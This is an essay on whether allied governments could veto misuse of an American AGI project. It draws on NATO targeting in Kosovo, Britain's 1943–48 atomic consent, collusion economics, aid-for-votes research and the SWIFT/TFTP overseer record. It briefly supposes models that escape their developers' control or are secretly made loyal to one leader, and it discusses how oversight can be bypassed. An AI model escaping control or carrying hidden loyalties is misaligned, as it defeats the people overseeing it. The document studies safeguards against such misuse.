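During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, allies exercised something close to a veto over American military power. The alliance, which then had 19 members, began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March to stop violence against Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. Its leaders expected a few days of strikes to be enough and had approved only about 50 targets in advance, but the campaign lasted 78 days.

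*Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes how NATO chose its targets. American doctrine lets the commander of an operation pick individual targets within general guidance from political leaders. But in the Kosovo campaign, governments wanted to check fixed targets one by one for the risk to civilians and for political sensitivity. A proposed target might go up through several levels of command to the American political leadership, NATO's governing council and some individual allied governments. This review often added two weeks.

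Of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved, 495 needed approval from someone above him. More than 150 were still waiting when the war ended. Nervous superiors withdrew some approvals when the aircraft were about to leave or already on their way. In one case, planners submitted several targets that together would have shut down an oil refinery but received permission for only some, so the refinery was not completely disabled.

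The need for allied consent also blocked whole kinds of action. At the start, governments approved no targets in central Belgrade, although senior officers thought strikes there would do most to change the minds of Yugoslavia's leaders. The need for unanimity ruled out a ground invasion, according to *Operation Allied Force*, a summary of a study by the American research organisation RAND. The full study, Benjamin Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, reports that NATO never gave political clearance to attack important early-warning radars in Montenegro, which was then part of Yugoslavia.

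*The NATO Way of War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the American air commander, Michael Short, told the Senate he would "have gone for the head of the snake" on the first night if he had been free to choose. Although the United States supplied about 70 per cent of the aircraft, the allies' veto changed how it fought the war.

The allied veto was more effective in one respect than the American legislature. On 28 April the House of Representatives tied 213 to 213 on a resolution to authorise the air operations, which the Senate had already passed. The resolution failed, but President Clinton continued the bombing, while allied governments were reviewing individual bridges as targets. He could act without the House's authorisation because he already commanded the armed forces, whereas he needed the allies' agreement to run a NATO operation.

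The allies could refuse to let the alliance do something, but they had no authority over what the United States did on its own. The United States ran part of the war under its own command. An American task force, Noble Anvil, controlled the American forces and was responsible for NATO's targeting. The American command in Europe, not NATO, assigned missions to the stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. Lambeth writes in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* that real-time information about targets did not always reach the allies, because American officials were still arguing over who should be allowed to see it.

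The national track probably existed more to keep weapons information secret than to evade allied objections, but it would be just as useful for evading them. A president who shared an AGI project with allies could likewise keep the models for intelligence and military work in an American channel and let the allies vote on everything else. The allies might then have a real veto over most of the project but not over the part that could threaten American democracy.

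Kosovo was also an easier case for reviewers than AGI would be. Destroying a bridge required a separate strike, so nothing happened to it while governments deliberated. But an agency's staff could switch a general-purpose model from checking tax returns to choosing which of the president's opponents to audit, without a new decision visible outside the agency. And the allies were judging harm to foreigners in an operation fought in their name; they had no say over how President Clinton governed the United States.

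### Did the allies prolong the war?

Some senior American officials told GAO that the campaign lasted two or three times as long as it would have without the political constraints. If they were right, the 78-day war could have ended in 26 to 39 days. Several thought the slower approach caused more damage to Yugoslavia overall and put pilots at greater risk by sending them back to targets of little value.

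These estimates came from officers who had wanted a different strategy, and there is no way to test them. They cover the whole gradual approach, including the lack of ground troops, and not just the vetting of targets. Some of the reviewers were American, and some of the quarrels that caused delays were among Americans. The US Army sent attack helicopters to Albania that never saw action, and Lambeth recounts how it resisted putting them under the air commander's control.

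Without allied consent, there might have been no campaign at all. Some senior American officials doubted that the bombing would have begun if certain allies had expected it to take almost three months. GAO thought that the departures from doctrine that frustrated the officers may have kept the alliance united. Two French legislators, Quilès and Lamy (1999), went further in *Rapport d'information*, arguing that democratic institutions and the debates they make possible give military action legitimacy and therefore make it more effective.

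An AGI project could gain in the same way if allied approval made other countries more willing to supply chips or accept its models. But the gain goes to a president who wants the alliance to succeed. In Kosovo the United States accepted delay in return for allied unity, which someone using AGI to stay in office might not value.

### What three months of waiting would cost

*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes the usual expectation that governments with many veto players are better at keeping commitments and worse at adapting to change. Slow adaptation matters a great deal for AI. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. If allied approval had delayed each launch by three months, users would have received Mythos 5 in September, just as its successor was ready.

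A delay of this kind keeps the public about one version behind, but it doesn't have to slow research. The developers can work on the next model while the board considers the last one, so a three-month wait for every release makes each one only three months late, and the delays don't add up. The delay harms people who would have used the model, including those who need it to find and fix flaws in their software before someone else exploits them.

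A veto slows development much more if the developers need approval before using a model to build its successor, because the delays accumulate. Suppose each generation takes six months of work. A three-month wait for approval extends that to nine, so in three years the project produces four generations instead of six.

How quickly these waits would erase the American lead over China depends on its size, which outsiders can only estimate because developers in both countries may keep their best models to themselves. If China advances at the speed the United States would have managed without the waits, each wait would shorten the lead by three months. A four-month lead would vanish during the second wait, an eight-month lead during the third, and a one-year lead at the end of the fourth.

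A stop would lose more progress if AI were doing its own research. If the project were moving at three times today's pace, a three-month stop would forgo progress that would take nine months at today's pace. If China continued at today's pace, the project's existing lead would shrink by only three of those months, and the other six would be growth in the lead that never happened. But China might use the time to reach the same acceleration.

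Supporters such as MacAskill reasonably reply that they want delay at dangerous moments. If a new generation of models might escape its developers' control or bring one person to power, three months of testing could be the best use of the lead. Even an unused veto might help, because the developers would have to explain the model to people who do not work for them.

A routine approval process uses up the lead at fixed intervals, even when there is little danger. A project with an eight-month lead that stops for three months before each of two ordinary generations has only two months left when it reaches an alarming one. It would do better to decide small matters quickly and save the time for a pause at the generation that worries people. The United States could order that pause without allied consent, since it would hold a majority of the votes. The allied veto adds the power to impose a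 pause that the American side doesn't want. This power is useful when the American side is the danger, but it wastes lead time when the allies are mistaken or are holding out for a trade concession.

### Narrow and broad vetoes

A foreign veto can be narrow, covering a few kinds of decision such as changing whom the models obey, or broad, covering most of what the project does. The narrowest veto an ally has held over a major American weapon was Britain's over the atomic bomb from 1943 to 1948, which mainly covered whether to use the bomb.

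Broad vetoes leave less room to do harmful things under another name, but they spread reviewers' attention thinly. A team of ten experts has about 2,200 working days a year. If allies must approve 500 decisions, the team can spend about four and a half days on each. If they must approve only 20, it can spend 110 days on each, which might be enough to examine training data and not just read the developer's summary. A plotter could hide a harmful decision more easily among 500 than among 20, especially if the allies were used to approving nearly everything.

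A broad veto also gives honest officials a reason to work around it. If a security repair has to wait two weeks for a foreign signature, staff will invent an emergency procedure or move the work into a national channel, and that will come to seem normal. A later president with worse intentions would inherit the workaround and the justification for it. Tsebelis sees a more general danger in presidential systems, where a government that cannot solve its problems may be replaced by a military regime. Allied vetoes alone are unlikely to cause that in the United States, but a president who wants to escape all restraint could justify doing so by saying that foreigners were preventing him from protecting the country.

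NATO's governments somewhat narrowed their veto over targets as the Kosovo campaign went on. Later in the war, the commanding general could approve a fixed military target himself if he expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. More dangerous or sensitive targets still went to his superiors, which kept the decisions most likely to cause outrage under political control.

An AGI project could use similar thresholds, but somebody has to estimate whether a decision crosses them. During the Kosovo campaign, the military's own casualty forecast could determine whether a target was referred to politicians. If developers may decide which changes to a model are minor, a dishonest manager could classify a change that gives the model a new loyalty as minor. The agreement should therefore let any founder require a review of a decision that managers have classed as routine, with a short deadline so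 that this power does not become a second broad veto.

The decisions that most directly affect power concentration are domestic, such as whether police may use AGI to watch political meetings. Americans would also be least willing to put these decisions to a foreign vote. A president who refused to allow such a vote could expect support even from people who distrust him, and Congress might well agree with him.

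A veto over the models' loyalties avoids some of this difficulty. If the same models serve several countries, each government has an interest in making sure they do not secretly obey one man, and a rule against such loyalty also protects Americans. Allied governments would then have to consent to removing the rule, but not to how an American police force operates. Even with this narrower veto, a president could still do a great deal of damage with models that had no loyalty to him, as long as his orders were legal or looked legal.

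## The British veto over the atomic bomb, 1943 to 1948

Britain's veto over the atomic bomb is the closest precedent for an allied veto over an American AGI project, and it is the one that Forethought's paper on coups cites. Britain held the veto for less than four and a half years, during which the United States asked for British consent once and received it.

### What Britain gained at Quebec

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm, as Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Lord Cherwell, Prime Minister Winston Churchill's science adviser, had warned that whoever owned the plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much he trusted a neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself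 completely at his mercy". A year later the Americans had overtaken Britain, which lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the British research "a dwindling asset" that Britain had to trade while the Americans still wanted it.

The *Quebec Agreement*, signed by Roosevelt and Churchill on 19 August 1943, barred each country from using the bomb against the other. Neither could use it against third parties "without each other's consent", or give third parties information about it unless both agreed. Because the United States was paying for most of the work, Churchill let the president decide what share of any postwar commercial benefits Britain would receive.

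The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee would agree on a programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. Its members could exchange information freely, but the British would learn about the design and running of the large plants only through special arrangements that the committee approved. The committee had no voting rule and remained under the governments' control, so it could not overrule either of them. The agreement did not specify who in London or Washington could consent to using the bomb.

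### How Britain gave its consent

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a secret memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the atomic bomb project.

*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) uses British archives to trace what happened next. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer. On 2 May Anderson asked Churchill for his views. Churchill took nearly three weeks to reply, and another four weeks to return the instructions Anderson had drafted for Wilson. He initialled the final version on 1 July.

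Wilson gave Britain's consent at the Pentagon on 4 July. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records his statement in two sentences, the second noting that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with the president. The committee took note and moved on to other business, including what to tell Stalin.

Churchill's consent covered any number of bombs on any Japanese target, and he gave it 12 days before the weapon was first tested. If Britain had agreed to only one bomb at a time, Washington would have had to ask again in the three days between Hiroshima and Nagasaki. An AGI agreement could likewise require separate consent for each use of a dangerous model, although allies would then have to answer far more requests.

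The Americans did ask for Britain's consent, which offers some encouragement to supporters of allied vetoes. Harry Truman had been president for less than three weeks when Wilson wrote to London, and he had inherited the promise from Roosevelt. No court could have enforced it, and hardly anyone knew it existed. But both governments wanted to defeat Japan, so Washington gave up very little by keeping the promise.

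### Why Britain agreed so easily

Historians have offered three explanations, and each has a different implication for an AGI veto.

The British official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought Britain was too weak to object. In their view, ministers and officials knew their opinion counted for little in the Pacific war, and hoped that consenting readily would persuade Washington to continue atomic cooperation afterwards. If the historians are right, the episode supports the sceptics' doubts about allied leverage and their fear that allies who depend on an AGI project will not confront its leader.

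Other historians, including Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a source of power after the war, mainly against the Soviet Union. If so, he wanted what the Americans wanted and would have had no reason to use his veto, which Tsebelis would call "absorbed". This suggests that an allied leader who expects to share in the power from an AGI project may be a poor judge of how the American leader uses it.

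Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as having a single view. He finds that Churchill's three main atomic advisers (Anderson, Cherwell and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington) all had doubts about using the bomb without diplomatic preparation. They feared that a sudden attack would damage relations with the Soviet Union and make it harder to bring the weapon under international control.

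In March 1944 Anderson asked Churchill to brief the war cabinet, the service ministers and the chiefs of staff, and to let a committee study international control. Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin and rejected the proposal, then rejected it again in April. His advisers then arranged for him to meet the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who favoured international control. Cherwell went along to show that Bohr had official support, but Churchill kept interrupting him to discuss other things. Bohr complained afterwards that Churchill had "scolded us like two schoolboys".

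The advisers then helped Bohr reach Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic when they met in August. Within a month Roosevelt had joined Churchill in rejecting the idea and ordering inquiries into whether Bohr was leaking secrets. Churchill guarded the subject so closely that Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister in late July 1945, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the bomb. Churchill had already consented to the attacks on Japan, but they took place after Attlee took office, so Attlee shared responsibility for them.

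Hymans thinks Churchill cared more about the partnership with America than about the weapon, and did not grasp how much the bomb would change world politics until he read the full test report on 22 July. The evidence that Churchill shut people out is strong, since it includes his own notes on their memoranda, but the evidence about what he understood is more indirect. His slow replies in May and June might show indifference, but he was also dealing with Germany's surrender and fighting a general election.

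The first explanation also holds in part. Cherwell, one of the doubters Hymans discusses, told Churchill in March 1945 that he did not believe Britain could intervene in the American debate at that stage. Hymans finds it hard to imagine that Britain could have vetoed something the Americans were determined to do. But he argues that British officials might have influenced American thinking while it was still unsettled, if Churchill had let them start in 1944.

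If Hymans is right, it matters a great deal who in an allied government holds the vote. MacAskill's plan would give the leaders of the founding members access to the kill switches, so a single prime minister could ignore experts who had spotted the danger. An ally could guard against this by requiring its leader to get written advice from its technical staff and consult a small committee of legislators before consenting. More people would then know the project's secrets, and Churchill refused to consult more widely partly to avoid that.

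Hymans's account also suggests that an ally should use its position before it is formally asked for consent. By the time Wilson asked for an answer, the Americans were weeks from having a bomb. An AGI project would similarly have built its training plans, budgets and military contracts around a model long before the board voted on deploying it.

### How Congress ended the veto

The partnership began to break down soon after the war. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Attlee thought this entitled Britain to American help with its new reactors. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* describes the telegrams that followed, in which Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant anything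 more. The Combined Policy Committee was supposed to settle such disputes, but in April 1946 its Canadian member sided with the Americans on the main legal point, and the committee sent the matter back to the governments.

In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the American programme under a civilian commission and made passing on its secrets punishable by death. The Act covered civilian as well as military information, so it cut Britain off from most of the information it had expected. It also prevented the United States from sharing responsibility for decisions to use the bomb, according to the National Security Archive (2005). Congress passed the Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised in the Quebec Agreement, which it did not learn of until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013).

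The disclosure angered Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, two leading Republicans on the joint congressional committee for atomic energy. They objected to the British veto and to Britain receiving half the uranium from the Belgian Congo while the American programme was short of it. Britain had meanwhile become heavily dependent on American money, and Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, a large programme of aid to Europe.

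The senators met Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, in November 1947. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Lovett promised to get rid of the consent clause and obtain most of Britain's uranium. Vandenberg was satisfied with the plan, but said he would propose conditions on aid to England if it failed. In December, Lovett asked the secretary of state to explain to the British foreign secretary that the talks were urgent, because the issue had to stay out of the aid debate (Lovett, 1947, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*).

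The negotiators finished on 7 January 1948 and recorded the result in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee as a "modus vivendi", a temporary working arrangement. It cancelled most of the earlier atomic agreements as "null and of no effect", according to the U.S. State Department (1952). This general wording ended the British veto, although the arrangement did not mention the use of the bomb.

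Two weeks later, Lovett drafted a cheerful report for the congressional committee, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948). The United States would receive the Congo's entire uranium output for two years, and Britain would give up most of its stockpile of about 3,200 tons. In return, Britain would receive technical information in agreed areas, under terms Lovett called "heavily loaded in our favor". The British had arrived with orders not to part with "a single pound" of the stockpile. Lovett describes this resistance over uranium but none over the veto, although he was writing for legislators who wanted to hear that Britain had given up the veto without protest.

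Even that limited benefit was insecure. Hewlett and Duncan describe in *Atomic Shield* how Hickenlooper and Vandenberg confronted the defence secretary in August 1948, after learning that an American metallurgist had permission to discuss plutonium with British scientists. Officials telephoned and cabled to stop him, and found that he had not yet visited them. The affair left technical cooperation "almost in shambles", seven months after Britain had given up its veto.

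The Quebec Agreement's secrecy helped it survive the war but left it without defenders in Congress. Legislators discovered that a president had given a foreign government a say over the country's most powerful weapon without telling them, and many would probably have disliked the idea even if he had told them. The agreement was also easy to end because it was informal. Roosevelt had granted the veto without a treaty, and Lovett's lawyers advised him that the arrangement replacing it did not need Senate approval either.

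An AGI veto that Congress had debated and written into law would be harder to remove in this way, but the senators' reaction in 1947 suggests that it would also be hard to pass. The pressure to remove the British veto came from elected legislators doing their job, not from a would-be autocrat. A president who later wanted to escape an AGI veto might find legislators willing to help for respectable reasons.

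### From consent to being kept informed

Britain tried to recover some influence during the Korean War. On 30 November 1950 Truman told reporters that there had "always been active consideration" of using the bomb, and an alarmed Attlee flew to Washington the following week.

After speaking to Attlee privately on 7 December, Truman told the assembled officials that the two countries had always been partners in the matter and that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Jessup (1950) records in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* that Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down did not improve it.

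Truman's advisers had recommended that he make no commitment restricting American action. The next day they met him in his office, where Lovett reminded everyone how strongly the senators had objected to the Quebec clause. They drafted a public statement in which Truman said only that he wanted to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might lead to the bomb's use. Brown writes that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had to restrain the president from promising to obtain British consent.

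The Americans left the spoken promise out of their official account of the talks. When they found it in the British minutes, they asked the British to delete it, arguing that the president had since corrected himself. The British removed it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own files. Jessup's note survived as a single copy in the secretary of state's office.

| Date | What the United States offered Britain | Form |
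|---|---|---|
| August 1943 | No use against third parties without British consent | Secret signed agreement |
| January 1948 | No commitment on use | Agreed minute of a committee |
| 7 December 1950 | Consultation before the president considered use | Spoken promise |
| 8 December 1950 | A desire to keep the prime minister informed | Public statement |

In a little over seven years, Britain had lost first its veto and then its right to be consulted, and could only hope to be told. The British public could not easily follow the change. Papers Past's *Use of Atom Bomb* reported that Attlee assured the House of Commons there was "no difference between us on this vital matter". Churchill, now leader of the opposition, asked for a clearer definition.

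Attlee was confident because, according to the National Security Archive, the British believed that Truman's personal word would hold as long as he was president. When they asked his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, to renew it in March 1953, he refused. His administration wanted to keep its freedom of action and worried that other allies would ask for the same promise.

Allies that accept private assurances about AGI could end up in Attlee's position, telling their voters that they have a say when the American record contains no such commitment. Publishing the text of an agreement would prevent some of this confusion and let Americans who want to keep the allied check see when their government is weakening it.

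### How far the precedent applies to AGI

Like the AGI project MacAskill proposes, the wartime bomb project combined the work of several friendly countries under American leadership. The allies' contributions mattered most at the start, and an ally that had given up its own programme later depended on American goodwill. These similarities make the loss of Britain's veto a reasonable guide to what could happen to an AGI veto once the United States no longer needed its partners.

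We can learn much less from this precedent about power inside the United States. The consent clause covered only the use of the bomb against other countries. Roosevelt did not have to ask Churchill before using the army, the police or the secrecy of the bomb project against Americans. Washington also could not have hidden a breach for long, because the world would have noticed an atomic bombing. Most misuse of AI at home would be much less visible.

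One part of the Quebec Agreement helped to concentrate power. Each country needed the other's permission to share information with third parties, so either could keep everyone else out. In 1945 Anderson wanted to promise France fair treatment, partly because French scientists held important atomic patents, but Churchill refused to consider it. In an AGI project, a similar rule could let one ally stop the others from giving outside auditors or legislators the information they needed. An agreement could avoid this by exempting evidence of misuse from any such veto.

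Britain had no physical means of enforcing its rights. It sent a scientist and a military officer to Tinian, the Pacific island from which the bombers took off, and they watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane, but the Americans did not need their cooperation to drop the bomb. MacAskill's proposals to split the model weights and give allies kill switches are meant to provide a physical means of enforcement. Britain later had more success by bargaining over American bases on its soil.

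Britain also had a claim on uranium that the Americans badly needed, but it gave up most of that claim in the same settlement that ended the veto. It could have tried to use the uranium to keep the veto, though it needed American aid so much that the attempt could easily have failed. An ally with a chip industry would face a similar choice if Washington offered it a generous deal for its machines and asked it to give up an embarrassing clause in return.

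The alliance also created a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and later led theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who signed the committee's minutes for December 1947, was also a Soviet agent. Americans spied for Moscow too, but the British cases gave opponents of cooperation a strong argument, and Fuchs's exposure in 1950 ended the slim remaining prospect of a joint weapons programme.

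By then Britain had decided not to rely on American promises. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly approved a British bomb after Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that the country could not accept an American monopoly. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952 and later developed a hydrogen bomb. Brown writes that the hydrogen bomb seemed to offer the only way to restrain one superpower, the United States, while deterring the other. Britain and the United States resumed full nuclear cooperation in 1958, after Soviet satellite launches had alarmed Washington.

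Britain could build its own bomb because it could afford one, even with an economy exhausted by war. Its experience supports Bengio's plan for several democracies to run their own advanced laboratories more than it supports a veto inside an American project. Building their own AGI would cost allies much more.

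## Whether foreign overseers stay independent

An ally that knows about a dangerous plan and has the votes to stop it may still let the plan through. An American leader can bring this about by paying the ally, threatening it, controlling what it knows, or relying on its officials to see the matter as the leader's own staff do.

A leader can seek an ally's consent by offering something it wants, such as a data centre or a lower tariff, or by threatening something it already has. If the ally accepts an offer, he has to deliver it, but he never has to carry out a threat that works. He might therefore threaten eight governments at once when he had the means to reward only two or three.

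Laws against bribery do not stop foreign overseers from depending on the project for information or sharing its outlook. An honest overseer can still approve the wrong thing if he sees only what project staff show him. An overseer who has all the facts but shares the project's outlook may weigh them as his American colleagues would, because they had the same training and fear the same enemies.

A company head can offer investment to an allied government and a well-paid job to its inspector, but he cannot withdraw American troops. A president can use all four methods, and the allies may be the only overseers he does not already command.

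### The price of an honest supervisor

Economists have studied collusion between overseers and the people they oversee since the 1980s. Tirole (1985), in the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes an organisation with three layers. For example, a factory owner (the principal) who cannot watch a worker (the agent) hires a supervisor to do it. If the supervisor finds evidence that the worker wants hidden, the two can make a deal at the owner's expense. Tirole argues that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top.

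A simplified version of this reasoning shows how much the principal must pay the supervisor to report honestly. Suppose the agent would lose b if the evidence came out, so he will pay up to b to keep it hidden. Secret favours are awkward to deliver, so each dollar he spends is worth only k dollars to the supervisor, where k is between 0 and 1. The supervisor will report what he finds if the principal pays him more than kb to do so. If exposure would cost a company head $10 million and k is 0.3, a reward of just over $3 million is enough.

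No reward for overseers is enough against a president who hopes to stay in office for life, because he would give almost anything to avoid exposure. The designers of an AGI project would instead have to make favours hard to hide and make sure a leader would have to win over many people rather than one.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes two deals an agent can make with a supervisor: paying him to misreport what he has found, and paying him beforehand to stop looking. In its model, the principal can ignore the second danger if looking is easy and likely to turn something up. For an AGI project, that favours usage logs that reach every overseer automatically. A bribed inspector can stop requesting inspections without anyone noticing, but he would have to ignore a log that arrives every morning and that his colleagues can also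 read.

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) argues that checks on power can make bribery easier. When checks limit what politicians can gain from office, a smaller bribe is enough to tempt them. In countries with weak institutions and a rich, organised elite, voters may therefore prefer a president with few checks on him, because he costs the elite more to bribe, even though he takes more for himself. An earlier version of the paper supports the model with case studies of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela and survey evidence on Latin American voters' attitudes.

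The three economists were writing about domestic checks, but foreign ones could have the same weakness. An ally with about 2 per cent of an AGI project's votes gains little from its seat, so a modest offer might be worth more to it than its vote. Americans might also come to believe that a company had bought the allies' votes. A president who wanted to abolish the foreign veto could then present himself as the honest alternative, and some voters would have a sensible reason to agree.

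### American aid and the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council offers a good test of whether countries receive more money when they hold influential positions, because ten of its fifteen seats rotate on fixed two-year terms and the other five are permanent. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent when it joined the council, and its aid from the UN by 8 per cent. The increase in UN aid seemed to come mainly through UNICEF, the children's fund, where the United States has a lot of influence.

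Aid to a country rose when it joined the UN Security Council and fell when it left. This timing counts against the explanation that countries won seats because they were becoming more important anyway, which would have attracted aid whether or not anyone wanted their votes. Aid also rose more in years when the council had important business, which two economists identified by counting New York Times stories about the council, as Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006) explains. Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes* puts the rise in a developing country's aid at 166 per cent when the council was very active.

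*Buying Votes and International Organizations* compares aid and loans with the votes that council members cast between 1960 and 2015. This comes closer to proving that aid changed votes than a rise in aid alone does. Its theory is that a powerful country pays openly when its own public approves of the recipient, and otherwise pays through an international organisation in which it is a major shareholder. An AGI project would give a president another way to do this, because the United States would hold a majority on ordinary questions. Those might include where to build and whom to hire, so the president could reward a helpful ally without asking Congress for money.

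The countries that received the aid were mostly much poorer than the founding members MacAskill proposes. Germany would not change its vote for a few million dollars. But Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, which matters far more to them than aid.

Threats are harder to count because a successful threat involves no payment. In November 1990 Yemen voted in the UN Security Council against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat reportedly told Yemen's ambassador that it would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States soon cut Yemen's aid. But pressure does not always work. In early 2003 Chile and Mexico, then members of the council, declined to back a resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, although they cared a great deal about trade with the United States. Their voters strongly opposed the war and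 were following the debate. The board of an AGI project would probably vote in secret, so an ally would have less public support at home for resisting pressure.

### Officials who agree with Washington

When a foreign overseer agrees with Washington, it is hard to tell whether the evidence persuaded them or they already shared its outlook. In 2009 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, chose the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano as its next head. Before he took office, American diplomats reported in a confidential cable that he had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on key decisions, including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. WikiLeaks obtained the cable, and newspapers published it in 2010.

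The cable gives the diplomats' version of what Amano said, and he had good reason to please an important member state. His later conduct is mixed evidence of his independence. In 2011 the agency published evidence of past weapons research in Iran, which supported American suspicions. But after President Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, Amano continued to report that Iran was keeping to its limits. An overseer who thinks like American officials may therefore resist a president who breaks with them, but is less likely to object to something that most of them accept.

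During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Canadian officials who shared Washington's outlook acted before their prime minister had agreed. Canada and the United States ran a joint air defence command, and Washington expected Canadian forces to go on alert with the Americans. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker, who had received about two hours' notice of President Kennedy's announcement, wanted to wait. His defence minister, Douglas Harkness, quietly told the forces to raise their readiness anyway, and the navy's Atlantic commander sent ships to sea. Diefenbaker agreed to the alert two days later.

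Harkness and the officers had not taken bribes. They thought the danger was real, and the joint command worked on the assumption that both countries would act together. Their behaviour shows that a prime minister may control his country's vote without controlling the people he has posted to a joint project. If he refused to release his country's part of the key to a model, staff who trusted their American colleagues might release it themselves. The weakness can also be at the top, as it was in 1945, when Churchill gave Britain's consent to the atomic bombing after keeping the question from most of his ministers. An agreement has to allow for both staff who act without their government's approval and a leader who consents without consulting most of his ministers.

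### Europeans inside the US Treasury

The best evidence that foreign overseers can stay independent comes from a counter-terrorism programme. After 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over records stored in the United States. At the start of 2010 SWIFT split its computers into separate American and European zones, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the European Union to keep the programme going. The European Parliament rejected the first version, and the two sides negotiated another, which took effect that August.

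The agreement has two main checks. Europol, the EU's police agency, must confirm that each Treasury request for a batch of records is as narrow as possible. Treasury analysts may then search the records only for people with a suspected link to terrorism, and independent overseers check the searches. SWIFT appoints most of the overseers, and the European Commission appoints at least one, who works inside the Treasury. The overseers can block a search that does not meet all the safeguards, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers*.

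The overseers have used this power regularly. By the time of the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), there were four overseers, three from SWIFT and one from the Commission. They checked every search within one working day, and the Treasury passed on no results until they had finished. The table combines figures from that review, the Commission's 2017 report of the same title, and its review of the period between them.

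| Period | Searches | Questioned | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to December 2015 | 27,095 | 450 | 45 | 0.17% |
| January 2016 to November 2018 | 39,020 | 645 | 53 | 0.14% |
| December 2018 to November 2021 | 29,807 | 697 | 114 | 0.38% |

Over almost eight years, the overseers questioned about one search in 54 and blocked about one in 450. They objected more in the last period, whereas they would probably have objected less over time if the Treasury had gradually won them over. The rise does not prove that they became stricter, since new analysts may have been writing careless searches, but it makes it hard to argue that the overseers approved searches automatically.

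The overseers blocked these searches because the terms were too broad. An analyst could presumably narrow the terms and try again, so the Treasury lost little. The reviews contain no case in which an overseer had to defy a senior official over something the official badly wanted.

The reviews also do not separate the figures for SWIFT's overseers from those for the Commission's. Each overseer can see which searches the others have picked and usually does not pick the same ones, so the Commission publishes only totals. It reports that its own appointee also blocked searches, but an outsider cannot tell whether he blocked most of the total or only a few.

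### How the overseers depended on the Americans

According to the European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012), the Treasury had to agree to the Commission's choice of overseer. American security rules also kept him from seeing some data in the early years. For part of 2016 to 2018, the European overseer was still waiting for some of the clearances he needed, so only SWIFT's overseer could check searches as they happened. Once the clearances arrived, he reviewed the searches he had missed. A late check still helps protect bank customers' privacy, but it could come too late to stop a seizure of power.

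The Europeans who reviewed the programme also had a limited view. In 2022 they examined a random sample of 20 searches and found nothing wrong. If 5 per cent of all searches had broken the rules, a sample of 20 would still have contained no violations 36 per cent of the time. The reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the Treasury checked their report for classified material before publication.

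The European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) concludes that the oversight is "functioning smoothly". The Commission is not a neutral judge, because it appoints one of the overseers and represents the EU in the reviews. The Commission also reports that an American privacy board reviewed the programme in 2020 and thought it protected individuals appropriately. The programme's good record may therefore be due as much to American rules as to foreign overseers.

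### Did Europol approve too much?

Europol's record is less reassuring than that of the overseers. Between February 2011 and September 2012, it received 21 American requests for records, asked for more information about three of them and rejected none. In the three later periods in the table, it handled another 90 requests without asking for more information about any of them.

The Commission attributes this to better paperwork. The documents supporting each request grew from 51 pages in August 2010 to 104 pages two years later, largely because Europol had asked for more detail. Europol has less reason to send a request back if it already includes that detail. But approval rates alone cannot show whether the requests have improved or Europol has stopped checking them carefully.

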